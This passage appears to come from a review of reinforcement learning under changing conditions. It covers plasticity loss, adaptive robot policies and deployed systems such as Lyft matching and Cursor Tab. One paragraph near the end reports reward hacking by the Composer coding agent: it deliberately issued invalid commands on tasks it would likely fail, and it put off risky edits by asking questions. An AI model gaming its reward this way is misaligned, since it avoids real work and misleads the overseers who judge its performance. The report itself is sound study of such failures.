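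The ant faced a new friction value each time, so the experiment did not show whether a network benefits when an old context returns. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Rainbow, a learner highly tuned for Atari video games. Rainbow played five games in a fixed cycle, with 20 million frames per visit, and kept its network and replay buffer when the game changed. The buffer held only a million frames, so when a game returned after 80 million frames of the other four, the buffer held no earlier experience of it.

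Rainbow played relatively well on its first visits. In most games it then learned more slowly on each return and finished with a worse policy, until it no longer improved. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% for a learner that had played only Alien. Fewer than 1% of Rainbow's units still produced a nonzero output.

Abbas and colleagues fixed this with a small change to the units. Each unit outputs both its sum and the negative of its sum, with whichever is negative set to zero. The dead unit in the earlier example would then output 0 and $3-x$, so part of it would always be active. With these units, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance in all five games.

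It still had to relearn each game on every visit. In three of the five games, it fell further and further behind a learner that had trained on that game without interruption. Restoring plasticity had let the network relearn, but the designer of a traffic signal that handles the same rush hour every morning wants to avoid relearning.

Smaller changes did less damage. When Abbas and colleagues cycled through variants of a single game, they found clear loss of plasticity in only one of the three games they tested, Breakout, where some variants let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, Rainbow recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores. Wear in a machine probably resembles a new variant more than a new game, which is mildly encouraging, but Abbas and colleagues found it hard to judge in advance which contexts are similar enough. Some of their experiments took 50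 days, and the main results average only five runs. They present their results as a demonstration that such failures can happen, not that they always do.

### Explanations and newer remedies

Later theory helps explain why ordinary training does not undo the damage. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) describe two traps, frozen units (like the dead unit above) and cloned units. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, training gives them identical corrections, so they remain identical. Random resets can free a network from both traps, which fits Dohare and colleagues' finding that continual backpropagation worked better than a weight penalty alone.

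*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) also attributes the problem to a loss of diversity inside the network, and to gradients that shrink during training. Its remedy, Sample Weight Decay, restores gradient size in learners that use replay buffers and improved results on difficult simulated humanoid tasks.

Some selective resets work better than others. Dohare and colleagues also tried ReDo, which scores units differently and resets them at fixed intervals. In a comparison they call preliminary, ReDo with a weight penalty did much better on the ant than standard PPO but worse than the penalty alone.

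### A pendulum with a rusting joint

Behdin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a fixed policy and a continuing learner, using a simulation they built of the rusting pendulum mentioned earlier. The controller chooses among seven torques to swing a rod upright and keep it there. Friction in the joint slows the rod at every step and grows roughly with the square of time. One learner trained through a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

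On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, the copies had not learned the larger torques that a stiff joint requires, and their performance fell while the learner's stayed close to the best possible. The same trend appeared across 30 runs, which the paper plots as curves without giving summary numbers.

This is good evidence that steady wear can make a policy fail if it was trained before the wear began, but it is weak evidence about deep learning, because the learner was not a neural network. It used fixed features of the rod's position and speed and learned only how much weight to give each one. It had no hidden units that could die, so the experiment avoids the problem that made the ant's controller fail. As in Alegre and colleagues' traffic test, the fixed policies had also never been trained under the changed conditions.

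### Change that does not wait for training

In most simulations, the environment stands still while the learner updates its policy. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real environments change in clock time, while researchers usually count learning in episodes. In their example, a robot has ten seconds to prepare to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If the robot acts every second, with one update between actions, it observes the box's path ten times but has a poorly trained policy. If it acts only at seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10, with three updates between actions, it has a better policy but forecasts the box's position less accurately.

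The ProST method forecasts the next episode's environment and trains the policy in that forecast. It chooses the training time by minimizing an upper bound on dynamic regret. In a test with training periods of one to five units, about four units worked best, and both shorter and longer periods did worse.

Lee and colleagues compared ProST with four other methods on three simulated robots. They varied the reward for moving forwards and kept the dynamics fixed. When this reward followed a sine wave, at five speeds, ProST earned the highest average reward in 12 of 15 cases. When it followed two sequences taken from real data, ProST came first in only two of six. A sine wave is easy to forecast, which may explain much of the difference. ProST also assumes that after each episode the learner gets a noisy reading of whatever is changing, and many plants have no sensor for this.

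The ant had 2 million steps to adapt to each new level of friction, and the same number of steps at the junction would take almost three years of clock time.

### Learning on a single machine

Simulated learners can often practise in many copies of an environment at once. Störck and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the learner has only one system, which may drift at any step and can never be returned to an earlier condition. Their example is a factory transport line with independent carts. Each cart wears at its own rate, so even neighbouring carts are not accurate copies of one another.

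Their method, space-sampled value decay, deliberately forgets. Alongside ordinary training, it picks random states $s'$ and moves the value of every action there a small step towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s',a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s',a)+\eta b$$

With a forgetting rate $\eta$ of 0.015, a value that receives no other updates moves halfway to the baseline after 46 such steps. Ordinary updates counteract the decay in states that the controller still visits. A network doesn't store values in separate entries that can be changed one by one, so the method adds a few random states to each training batch, with their decayed values as targets.

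Forgetting is worthwhile when the old estimate could be further from the truth than the baseline. Suppose an estimate was wrong by 1 when the controller last visited a state, the true value can drift by 0.01 per step, and the baseline is wrong by 5. After 400 steps, the old estimate's possible error reaches 5, and from then on the baseline is the safer guess. In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the method forgets gradually.

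In one test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley while its engine lost up to a quarter of its power. Each step subtracts one point, so no state can have a positive value. A standard deep learner still came to assign large positive values to states near the goal, and even a variant meant to prevent such overestimates produced estimates of about 6,000. With value decay, the estimates stayed within a few tens and the car kept reaching the goal in nearly all trials.

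The table gives the average reward over all of training in the six tests, with ten runs each. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Stops learning early | Standard learner | With value decay | Periodic full resets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole, weakening motor | 49 | 99 | 394 | 214 | 476 |
| Car in valley, weakening engine | −200 | −187 | −177 | −187 | −148 |
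| Pendulum on a cart of changing mass | 390 | 945 | 984 | 911 | 860 |
| Choosing a box, correct box switches | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spacecraft, continuous controls | −37 | −26 | −0.3 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Spacecraft, four discrete controls | −111 | −281 | 14 | 2 | 24 |

Value decay outperformed the standard learner in every test, but PPO came first in three. PPO discards its data after each update, so it does not learn from stale replay data. But it failed to learn the box task, and its performance on the pendulum dropped sharply late in training. A sixth method, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values, narrowly won the spacecraft test with continuous controls. Value decay had the best average rank, but its lead was not statistically significant. It also helped in most of the same tests without drift, so discarding outdated knowledge may account for only part of its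 benefit.

Störck and colleagues chose the forgetting rate, the baseline and the share of random states separately for each task after trying several values. An engineer with one transport line can't do this, because it would mean running the line's whole lifetime several times. Behdin and colleagues argue that researchers should count such tuning as part of deployment. Value decay also requires realistic random states, which are easy to generate for a robot with known joint limits but hard to generate for a controller that relies on camera images.

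### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for changing environments add artificial changes to tasks that researchers already use. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gymnasium, a popular collection of test environments. The user picks a parameter, such as gravity or the mass of a pole, and sets when and how it changes. The user also decides whether the controller is told nothing about each change, told that something changed, or told the size of the change. Controllers that plan ahead can also receive a snapshot of the current dynamics, but never of later ones.

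Keplinger and colleagues compared six algorithms and found that none was best overall. In one test, a character crosses a frozen lake, and after the change it moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. RATS, the risk-averse search described earlier, scored 0.97, while AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained network, scored 0.39. In a bridge-crossing test with the same 80% probability, AlphaZero scored 0.92 and RATS scored −0.01.

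Information about the change often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. These are the average rewards for balancing a pole whose mass kept changing:

| Algorithm | Without notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 149 | 703 |
| Tree search guided by a trained policy (best setting) | 109 | 1,392 |
| AlphaZero | 251 | 204 |
| Double deep Q-learning | 96 | 101 |

Controllers of real plants are rarely told how the dynamics have changed, so the right-hand column mostly shows how much a planner would gain from a perfect detector and model. All six algorithms trained and planned in stationary copies of the task and faced the changing version only during the test. The results therefore measure how well a prepared controller copes with change more than how well it learns over a long deployment.

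As an alternative, Abbas and colleagues test long-term learning by switching the learner between Atari games. The learner trains through every change and old games return, so the benchmark reveals both forgetting and loss of plasticity. However, the benchmark is unrealistic, because a switch between games is a larger and more sudden change than a boiler's controller, for example, would face.

None of these studies tests whether a method's rank on a benchmark predicts its performance on physical equipment. Failure is still informative, because a controller that collapses on an unchanging simulated floor is a poor candidate for years of unattended learning in a factory. Success is harder to interpret, because the simulated ant could fall thousands of times without damage and its reward was always measured correctly. The designers of these tests also chose which parameter would vary, while a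 plant can change in several ways at once, some of which no sensor records.

Several researchers think a shortage of benchmarks has held the field back. Behdin and colleagues call it one of the main barriers to research on continual learning, and an earlier, anonymous version of *NS-Gym* argues that it has hindered both systematic evaluation and progress. Keplinger and colleagues' review gives this view some support. Of the 11 earlier approaches they list, six assume the controller receives notice of a change and four assume it does not, so the published results are hard to compare. A shared toolkit makes experiments easier to build but does not settle which problem to study. Störck and colleagues used NS-Gym for three of their six tests, but they customized the changes and built the other three tests themselves, so their scores can't be compared with those of Keplinger and colleagues.

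The history of plasticity loss is also evidence against benchmarks being the main explanation for slow progress. Dohare and colleagues exposed PPO's collapse by running a standard task for 50 million steps instead of 3 million. The obstacles there were the time and computation that long experiments need, and the habit of stopping once the learning curve had levelled off.

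## Fixed policies trained to tolerate variation

A designer who switches learning off at deployment may still have prepared for change. If the possible contexts are known well enough to simulate, the designer can train one policy in all of them, and the changing environment becomes part of a larger stationary one. Suppose that context $c$ gives way to context $c'$ with probability $q(c'\mid c)$ at each step. The state and the context then evolve together as

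$$P(s',c'\mid s,c,a)=P_c(s'\mid s,a)\,q(c'\mid c)$$

where $P_c$ is the dynamics in context $c$. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the time, so the pairs $(s,c)$ form an ordinary MDP. Rush hours and road closures become random events within it, like the arrival of a car. Designers who assume a stationary environment therefore need not believe that the world stands still, only that their simulations cover the ways it changes. The main difficulty is that the controller often cannot observe $c$.

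### Adding the context to the state

When the context depends on the time, the designer can add the time to the state, as with the hour of day at the traffic signal. Each addition multiplies the experience that the controller needs. With both the hour and the weekday included, the junction has 324 × 24 × 7 = 54,432 states. The controller makes 80 decisions between eight and nine each Monday, or 4,160 a year, to cover 3,564 state-action pairs. A simulator can supply more practice for a typical Monday, but not for a particular future date, which will occur only once.

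Measured conditions are often more useful inputs than dates because their values recur. A robot that weighs its load can encounter a weight it was trained on, even though the date is new. This approach requires a sensor for every condition that matters, and training has to mix the conditions, which is easy in a simulator. If the network trains on one condition at a time, it may overwrite what it learned earlier, as happened to the network Hamadanian and colleagues trained.

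### Worst cases and averages

If the controller cannot observe the context, the designer can look for one policy that is acceptable in every context. A robust MDP replaces the single set of dynamics with a collection $U$ of possible ones, and the best policy is the one with the highest reward in its worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}\;V^{\pi}_{P}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{P}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. Suppose one traffic signal plan earns 10 points on an ordinary day and 2 on a day with a road closure, while a cautious plan earns 6 and 5. The cautious plan is the robust choice because its worst score is higher. If roads close on one day in 20, it earns an average of 5.95 points a day and the other plan earns 9.6, so the robust choice gives up more than a third of the reward. Standard solution methods can produce even more cautious policies because, to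 keep the calculation manageable, they assume the worst dynamics separately for each state and action, even if those dynamics could never occur together.

Domain randomization usually optimises average performance instead. The designer draws friction, mass, delays or traffic demand at random from chosen ranges and trains a single policy across the resulting simulations. In the signal example, this method would lead to the first plan, despite its bad days.

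A policy without memory must still act the same way in all contexts that look alike. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, explain how this limits quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. If a situation is dangerous for the least agile drones in the training mixture, the policy has to act cautiously there with every drone, even one agile enough to carry on with its task.

### What memory adds

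Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two actions, A and B. In the first context, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. A policy without memory averages 0.5 whichever actions it chooses. A policy that remembers its last action and reward can repeat any action that gave 1 and change after a 0. It then chooses the wrong action at most once at the start and once after each context switch. If the context switches every 100 steps, it averages about 0.99.

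If a third action gave a reward of 0.6 in both contexts, domain randomization without memory would settle on this safe action, while the policy with memory would still earn about 0.99. The advantage of memory shrinks as the context switches more often. If the context switched at random on half of all steps, the last reward would not help predict the next one, and the safe action would be the best choice.

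This policy is still fixed because its rule for choosing actions stays the same while the contents of its memory change. Instead of writing such a rule by hand, designers can train a network with memory in many contexts, and the network can learn to adapt because adapting earns more reward. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. When a transformer adapts by reading a record of recent events, they call it in-context learning.

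Real contexts are harder to recognise because a single bad result may be due to chance. A policy can also respond only to changes that affect something it observes. The robots below infer their context from how they move, not from rewards, so they can respond to a slippery floor but not to a new goal, unless the goal is one of their inputs.

### A robot hand and a walking robot

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained OpenAI's control policy for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts from one simulation calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly sets one parameter, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy performs well and narrows it if not. The policy had a memory and trained on about 13,000 simulated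 years of experience over several months.

On the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed at least half of the moves for a fully scrambled cube in six of ten trials, and all of them in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges never got halfway, but it had trained for much less time. When policies trained for two weeks with the same computing power, those using automatic randomization averaged 3.8 successful moves per trial and those using hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8. The best policy averaged 26.8, so much of the improvement came from longer training on a larger scale.

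Akkaya and colleagues tested the policy's memory in simulation. After the hand had flipped the cube successfully ten times, they erased the memory, changed the dynamics or disabled a joint. In each case the hand slowed down or failed more often, then improved again without any change to the policy's weights. A hand whose joint was disabled partway through never quite caught up with one whose joint had been disabled from the start.

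They also reran an older policy on a simpler task, turning a block to match a target. That policy had once averaged 18.8 successes in a row but now averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and the rest of the setup. The best new policy averaged 32. The older policy too had a memory and had trained with hand-picked randomization, so neither memory nor such randomization guarantees that a policy will keep working when its equipment changes.

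Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for walking robots, separates the policy from the part that identifies the context. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built it in three steps:

1. They trained a walking policy in simulation and gave it the true conditions, including payload, friction and motor strength. A small network compressed these 17 numbers into eight.
2. They trained a second network, the adaptation module, to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. A joint on a slippery floor, for example, responds differently to the same command.
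3. They froze both networks and ran them on a four-legged robot, where the module updated its estimate ten times a second.

During training, the simulator redrew the conditions about every 2.5 seconds on average, so change was itself part of the stationary training problem. In simulated tests, the conditions changed about every second and came from slightly wider ranges:

| Policy | Success rate |
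|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no estimate of the conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical conditions directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |

Memory closed four fifths of the gap between plain randomization and full information. Estimating the physical quantities themselves worked worse than making no estimate. Kumar and colleagues point out that several combinations of conditions can have the same effect on the robot, so an exact estimate is difficult and unnecessary.

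The physical robot also handled some conditions outside its training. It carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. It walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its simulated training had not included stairs. Each indoor test, including the payload test, had only about five trials.

### Hardware results from 2025 and 2026

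Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a similar design on another four-legged robot. Their module estimates joint limits and body weight from 0.4 seconds of movement. They restricted the front right leg or added a load, with ten trials per condition. Converted from their normalised scores, the success rates were:

| Change to the robot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
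|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation helped in every case, but the robot still failed half the time with the 5 kg load, even though it had trained with loads of up to 7 kg. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because the version without adaptation was the same policy given an incorrect description of the robot as unmodified. When Kumar and colleagues switched off their adaptation module in simulation, success fell to 52.1%, ten percentage points below a policy trained without one. Neither group compared its method on hardware with a policy trained by plain domain randomization.

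*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) went furthest beyond the training range. It trained one transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with a memory of up to 18 seconds that can include earlier falls. In simulation, the transformer controlled ten unfamiliar robot models with an average score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for specialist policies each trained on one model.

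Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a physical four-legged robot, which in effect left it with three legs, a condition it had not met in training. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking after two or three seconds. It also walked on stilts and, after they cut off its lower legs, learned to move with large swings of its thighs. A robot made to balance on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. Liu and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and give no success rates, so the tests show that such adaptation is possible but not how reliable it is.

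Work on drones shows that such a policy can be small and take little compute to train. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 separate policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, then trained one network to imitate them all. The process took about 36 hours on a laptop, and the final network had only 2,084 parameters. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Nine were within the range of the training simulations, and the tenth had a flexible frame that the simulations did not cover.

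An earlier controller, from *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024), handled simulated drones across a range up to 16 times wider than its training range. On hardware, it flew two drones, one 3.7 times as heavy as the other, and adapted to off-centre loads and motor failures.

*H-Zero* (2025) reports that a policy trained on many simulated humanoid robots was moderately successful on unfamiliar real ones, but the robots moved jerkily, drifted from the commanded speed and became unstable at high speeds. A few rounds of further training for each robot made the policy more stable.

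### Matching the best regret rates without learning

The theoretical result by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerns transformers whose parameters stay fixed after training. During training, the transformer sees many recorded runs and learns to predict the actions an expert algorithm would have chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out the main operations of MASTER, the method that restarts a learner when its rewards no longer fit its estimates. Some layers limit the transformer to recent parts of its input. Others test for a change and, if they detect one, blank out the old data so that the network can start afresh.

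This is how the transformer inherits MASTER's regret rates. The result depends on MASTER's own analysis being correct and on the very large number of training runs noted earlier. It also assumes that a large enough transformer can imitate the expert almost perfectly, with an error of at most $1/T^3$. The variation budget counts changes in rewards but not in dynamics, so it would not measure a road closure that changes how queues move.

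The experiments used far fewer runs and simpler problems. In one test, the transformer chose among ten options whose rewards rose and fell in a wave. It trained on 400,000 examples, with waves that repeated every 50, 67, 100 or 200 steps. It did better than the expert algorithms on a new wave within that range, which repeated every 56 steps, but not on one that repeated every 40 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too few fast-changing examples in training.

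### How far simulated variety reaches

Behdin and colleagues object that such methods give a policy a good start but leave it limited by the dynamics of a finite training phase. The results above suggest that this limit exists but is hard to locate. A walking robot coped with twice the heaviest load it had trained with, while a transformer lost its advantage when rewards changed only slightly faster than in training. The training range alone did not predict either outcome. Designers therefore have to find the limit by testing, and they can test only the changes that someone has thought of.

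The length of the memory is another limit. With 18 seconds of memory, a policy can detect a heavy load or a slippery floor, and it can also handle slow wear if the joints' recent movements reveal their current condition. At 50 steps a second, 18 seconds is about 900 steps. At the traffic junction, 900 decisions cover 11 hours, so this morning's rush hour would be gone from memory before tomorrow's began. A policy with fixed weights retains nothing from an experience that has left its memory, so it must work out an unfamiliar context again each time the context returns. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite memory can support enough exploration, and link actions to their later effects, over a long deployment.

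Simulating enough variety is also easier in some fields than in others. The physics of legs and propellers is well understood, but Liu and colleagues still had to design their space of robots by hand, and they say this may be difficult for other problems. Shoppers and traders are harder to simulate, especially when they respond to the controller.

For a short or well-understood task, these limits may not matter. A robot that carries known loads across a warehouse for an hour at a time needs to recognise its load and the floor, but it doesn't need to keep improving for years. Behdin and colleagues accept that fixed policies suited many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes, including controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion experiments. In these cases the environment was stationary or easy to simulate, or the deployment was too brief or localised for much drift. They object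 to treating longer deployments the same way, particularly when the system still receives a reliable reward signal it could learn from.

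## How deployed systems handle change

Deployed controllers differ in what happens to the policy after launch. Some operators keep it fixed, some retrain it on a schedule, and a few let it update from live results all day long. The systems below have published accounts detailed enough to compare:

| System | After launch | Time until feedback | What a bad decision causes | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
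| Cooling plants at two sites | Daily retraining | Five minutes for energy use, longer for some effects | Wasted energy, uncomfortable rooms | Existing rule-based controller |
| Puffer video streaming | Daily retraining, with fixed versions alongside | Seconds | A blurry picture or a stall | Older versions of the same model |
| Lyft driver matching | Continuous updating | Seconds for a match, two to three hours for its effect on the market | A long wait or an unserved request | Earlier matching algorithm |
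| Cursor Tab code suggestions | New version every 1.5–2 hours | Seconds | A distracting suggestion | Previous model |

The balloon and fusion controllers that Behdin and colleagues cite as successes of fixed policies fit none of these rows. When a policy runs for only one short experiment at a time, its designers can retrain it before the next.

### Daily retraining in two cooling plants

Commercial buildings stay in use for decades. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes running a learned controller on two chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

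Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. Neural networks predicted the energy use of 100,000 candidate combinations of settings and whether each would breach a limit on temperature or flow. The controller discarded the likely breaches and usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tried another to collect more informative data. Each day, the team retrained the networks on everything recorded so far. If no combination looked safe, the plant's existing rules took over.

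The learned controller and the existing rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex, even though engineers had tuned the existing rules just before the trial.

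Conditions changed in several ways while the plants ran. Scale, dirt and biofilm build up in heat exchangers over months or years, and efficiency jumps when someone cleans the exchangers. Temperature sensors drift, then jump back when technicians recalibrate them. Engineers also made several revisions during the experiment to the software that carried out the controller's commands. Luo and colleagues report that the policy learned to correct for some of the sensor errors.

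At one site the savings grew as the trial went on. Retraining may have contributed, but Luo and colleagues also suggest software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. They did not compare the system with a version that stopped retraining, because each of the two learned controllers would have needed enough time to operate across the full range of weather and loads.

Daily retraining also does not guarantee that a controller adapts within a day. Suppose a plant has run for 90 days when someone cleans the heat exchanger. If every day's data count equally, half of the data will describe the clean exchanger only after another 90 days. The networks can adapt sooner only if their inputs distinguish the clean exchanger from the dirty one.

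*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on these two trials as its evidence for commercial cooling, and describes them as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the better-known cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller there may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues, most of them from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, say their algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Their algorithm predicts the results of many settings and chooses the best, as predictive control also does, so the distinction between the two methods is a fine one.

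### An old model against a fresh one

Puffer, a research service based at Stanford, allowed a comparison that the cooling trials could not. It streams live television to viewers in the United States. It sends the video in chunks of about two seconds, and the server chooses the picture quality of each. If the quality is too high for the viewer's connection, the video stalls.

One of Puffer's algorithms, Fugu, uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner then chooses the quality. Fugu isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because the network learns to predict rather than to act, but its predictions can go out of date just as a policy can. The Puffer team therefore retrained the network every day on the previous 14 days of data, giving recent days more weight. Each retraining took about six hours on a 48-core server.

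Between August 2019 and early January 2020, the team randomly assigned viewers to the daily-retrained version or to one of four older versions, trained in February, March, April and May. Across 490,596 streams and 10.7 years of viewing, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even against versions up to 11 months old. They suggested that their viewers' connections may have changed little, or that fresh data add little once a model has been trained on enough data.

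The trial could have missed a modest benefit from retraining. Stalls are rare, so in Puffer's main experiment the margin of error on the share of time spent stalled was 13–21%, even with two and a half years of video per algorithm. The retraining comparison had only about two years of video per version.

The February 2019 version was still running in 2025, without retraining. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller et al., 2025) found that the share of time its streams spent stalled had fallen by about half. The paper attributes this to survivorship bias, in which viewers with good connections kept using Puffer while others left. Faster home internet could have had the same effect. Either way, the fixed policy's score improved because its viewers had better connections, so an operator cannot tell from a policy's score alone whether it is out of date. The operator has to compare it with a newly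 trained policy that serves similar viewers at the same time.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested how policies perform in a new place. They streamed video from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai to 11,156 paid viewers in the first half of 2025. Two of the algorithms, Maguro and Unagi, were policies trained with reinforcement learning in simulations built from Puffer's records. Both outperformed Fugu on Puffer, but on the new servers they spent 3.8 and 3.6 times as much time stalled as Fugu. A simple rule based on how much video the viewer's device has stored matched Fugu on stalls.

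The exact ratios are uncertain because the sessions averaged under three minutes and only 20 of the 510 hours came from Mumbai, but the reversal is large enough to matter. A policy can work for years with one group of users and still fail with another, and nobody could predict the failure from the original group's records.

### Matching drivers to riders at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft began redesigning the algorithm that matches drivers with riders in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted both the demand for rides and the supply of drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as the first documented ride-hailing system whose matching algorithm learns in real time.

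Every few seconds, the system gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. The scores come from a value function $V(s)$, which estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. Leaving out cancellations, the score of a trip is

$$\Delta=r+\gamma^{d}\,V(s')-V(s)$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip and $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination. Suppose that a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225, and that a $45 trip ends where the discounted expectation is $200. The score is 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. If the trip ended where drivers can expect only $170, the score would be −$10, and the system would favour a different match.

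The system also uses $\Delta$ to learn. After each match, it adds a small fraction of $\Delta$ to $V(s)$. With a step size of 0.1, the $20 score would raise the Oakland value from $225 to $227. A driver waiting without a fare lowers the local value slightly every four seconds. Values therefore rise where drivers are scarce and fall where they sit idle. In Miami, values rose well above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were few, and came back down within days.

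Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks for the value function but judged them too opaque to update in real time in such a critical part of the business. They instead used a weighted sum of entries for areas, times and vehicle types.

Lyft could not test the algorithm by splitting riders into two groups, because both groups would share drivers. If the new algorithm left drivers in better places, riders under the old one would benefit too. Lyft used a switchback experiment, which switches a whole city back and forth between two algorithms. Lyft reversed the order in the second week so that both algorithms ran at the same hours of the week. The analysts discarded data from around each switch. The market needed two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft had to use longer windows than usual, which lengthened the test.

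During the experiments, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the gain at more than $30 million a year, and extended the algorithm to all its markets in late 2021.

This is good evidence for the new algorithm as a whole, but it does not isolate the value of continued learning. The old algorithm took no account of future earnings, so the new one differed both in looking ahead and in continuing to update. Azagirre and colleagues' plot of driver values over two weeks in one San Francisco neighbourhood shows regular daily and weekly cycles, as well as differences between the weeks. A fixed table with one value for each hour of the week could reproduce the cycles, so live updates would be needed only to capture the differences between the weeks. To measure what those updates contribute, Lyft would have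 needed a third set of windows in which the algorithm looked ahead using such a table.

### Code suggestions that update every two hours

Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

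$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being right. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size.

Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. Each version therefore received about 25 to 33 million requests. In September 2025, Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

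These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers had previously accepted 30 suggestions in every 100, they would now accept about 30 in 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49, so the gain is mainly fewer interruptions. *The road to better completions*, from the rival developer GitHub, warns that focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's model made fewer suggestions, which partly answers that concern, but the company did not report how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

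Cursor compared the new model with one it had trained differently, so its result, like Lyft's, does not isolate the effect of continued learning. Cursor would also need to update Tab frequently even if programmers' habits never changed, because Tab uses a policy gradient method, which improves a policy using the results of that policy's own choices. After every update, the old results no longer fit the new policy, and Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. A direct test of the effect of continued learning would freeze a copy of the new model and randomly assign programmers to the frozen or the updating version for several months.

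Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In a randomised comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains could have come from any additional training, so they do not show that the model was keeping up with change.

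The Composer team is unusually open about its failures. It at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer could not lose reward on those examples, so it learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed through monitoring that the share of edits was falling, and changed the reward. A policy frozen at launch could not have developed either habit afterward.

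Cursor has changed since these accounts appeared. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that Cursor had become Grok Build. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture. Cursor's published update intervals may no longer apply.

### The case for learning throughout deployment

Behdin and colleagues argue that many more deployed systems should keep learning, using Lyft and Cursor Tab as their main examples. Their claim applies to what they call measurable deployment, in which a controller cannot reach the best possible policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after launch.

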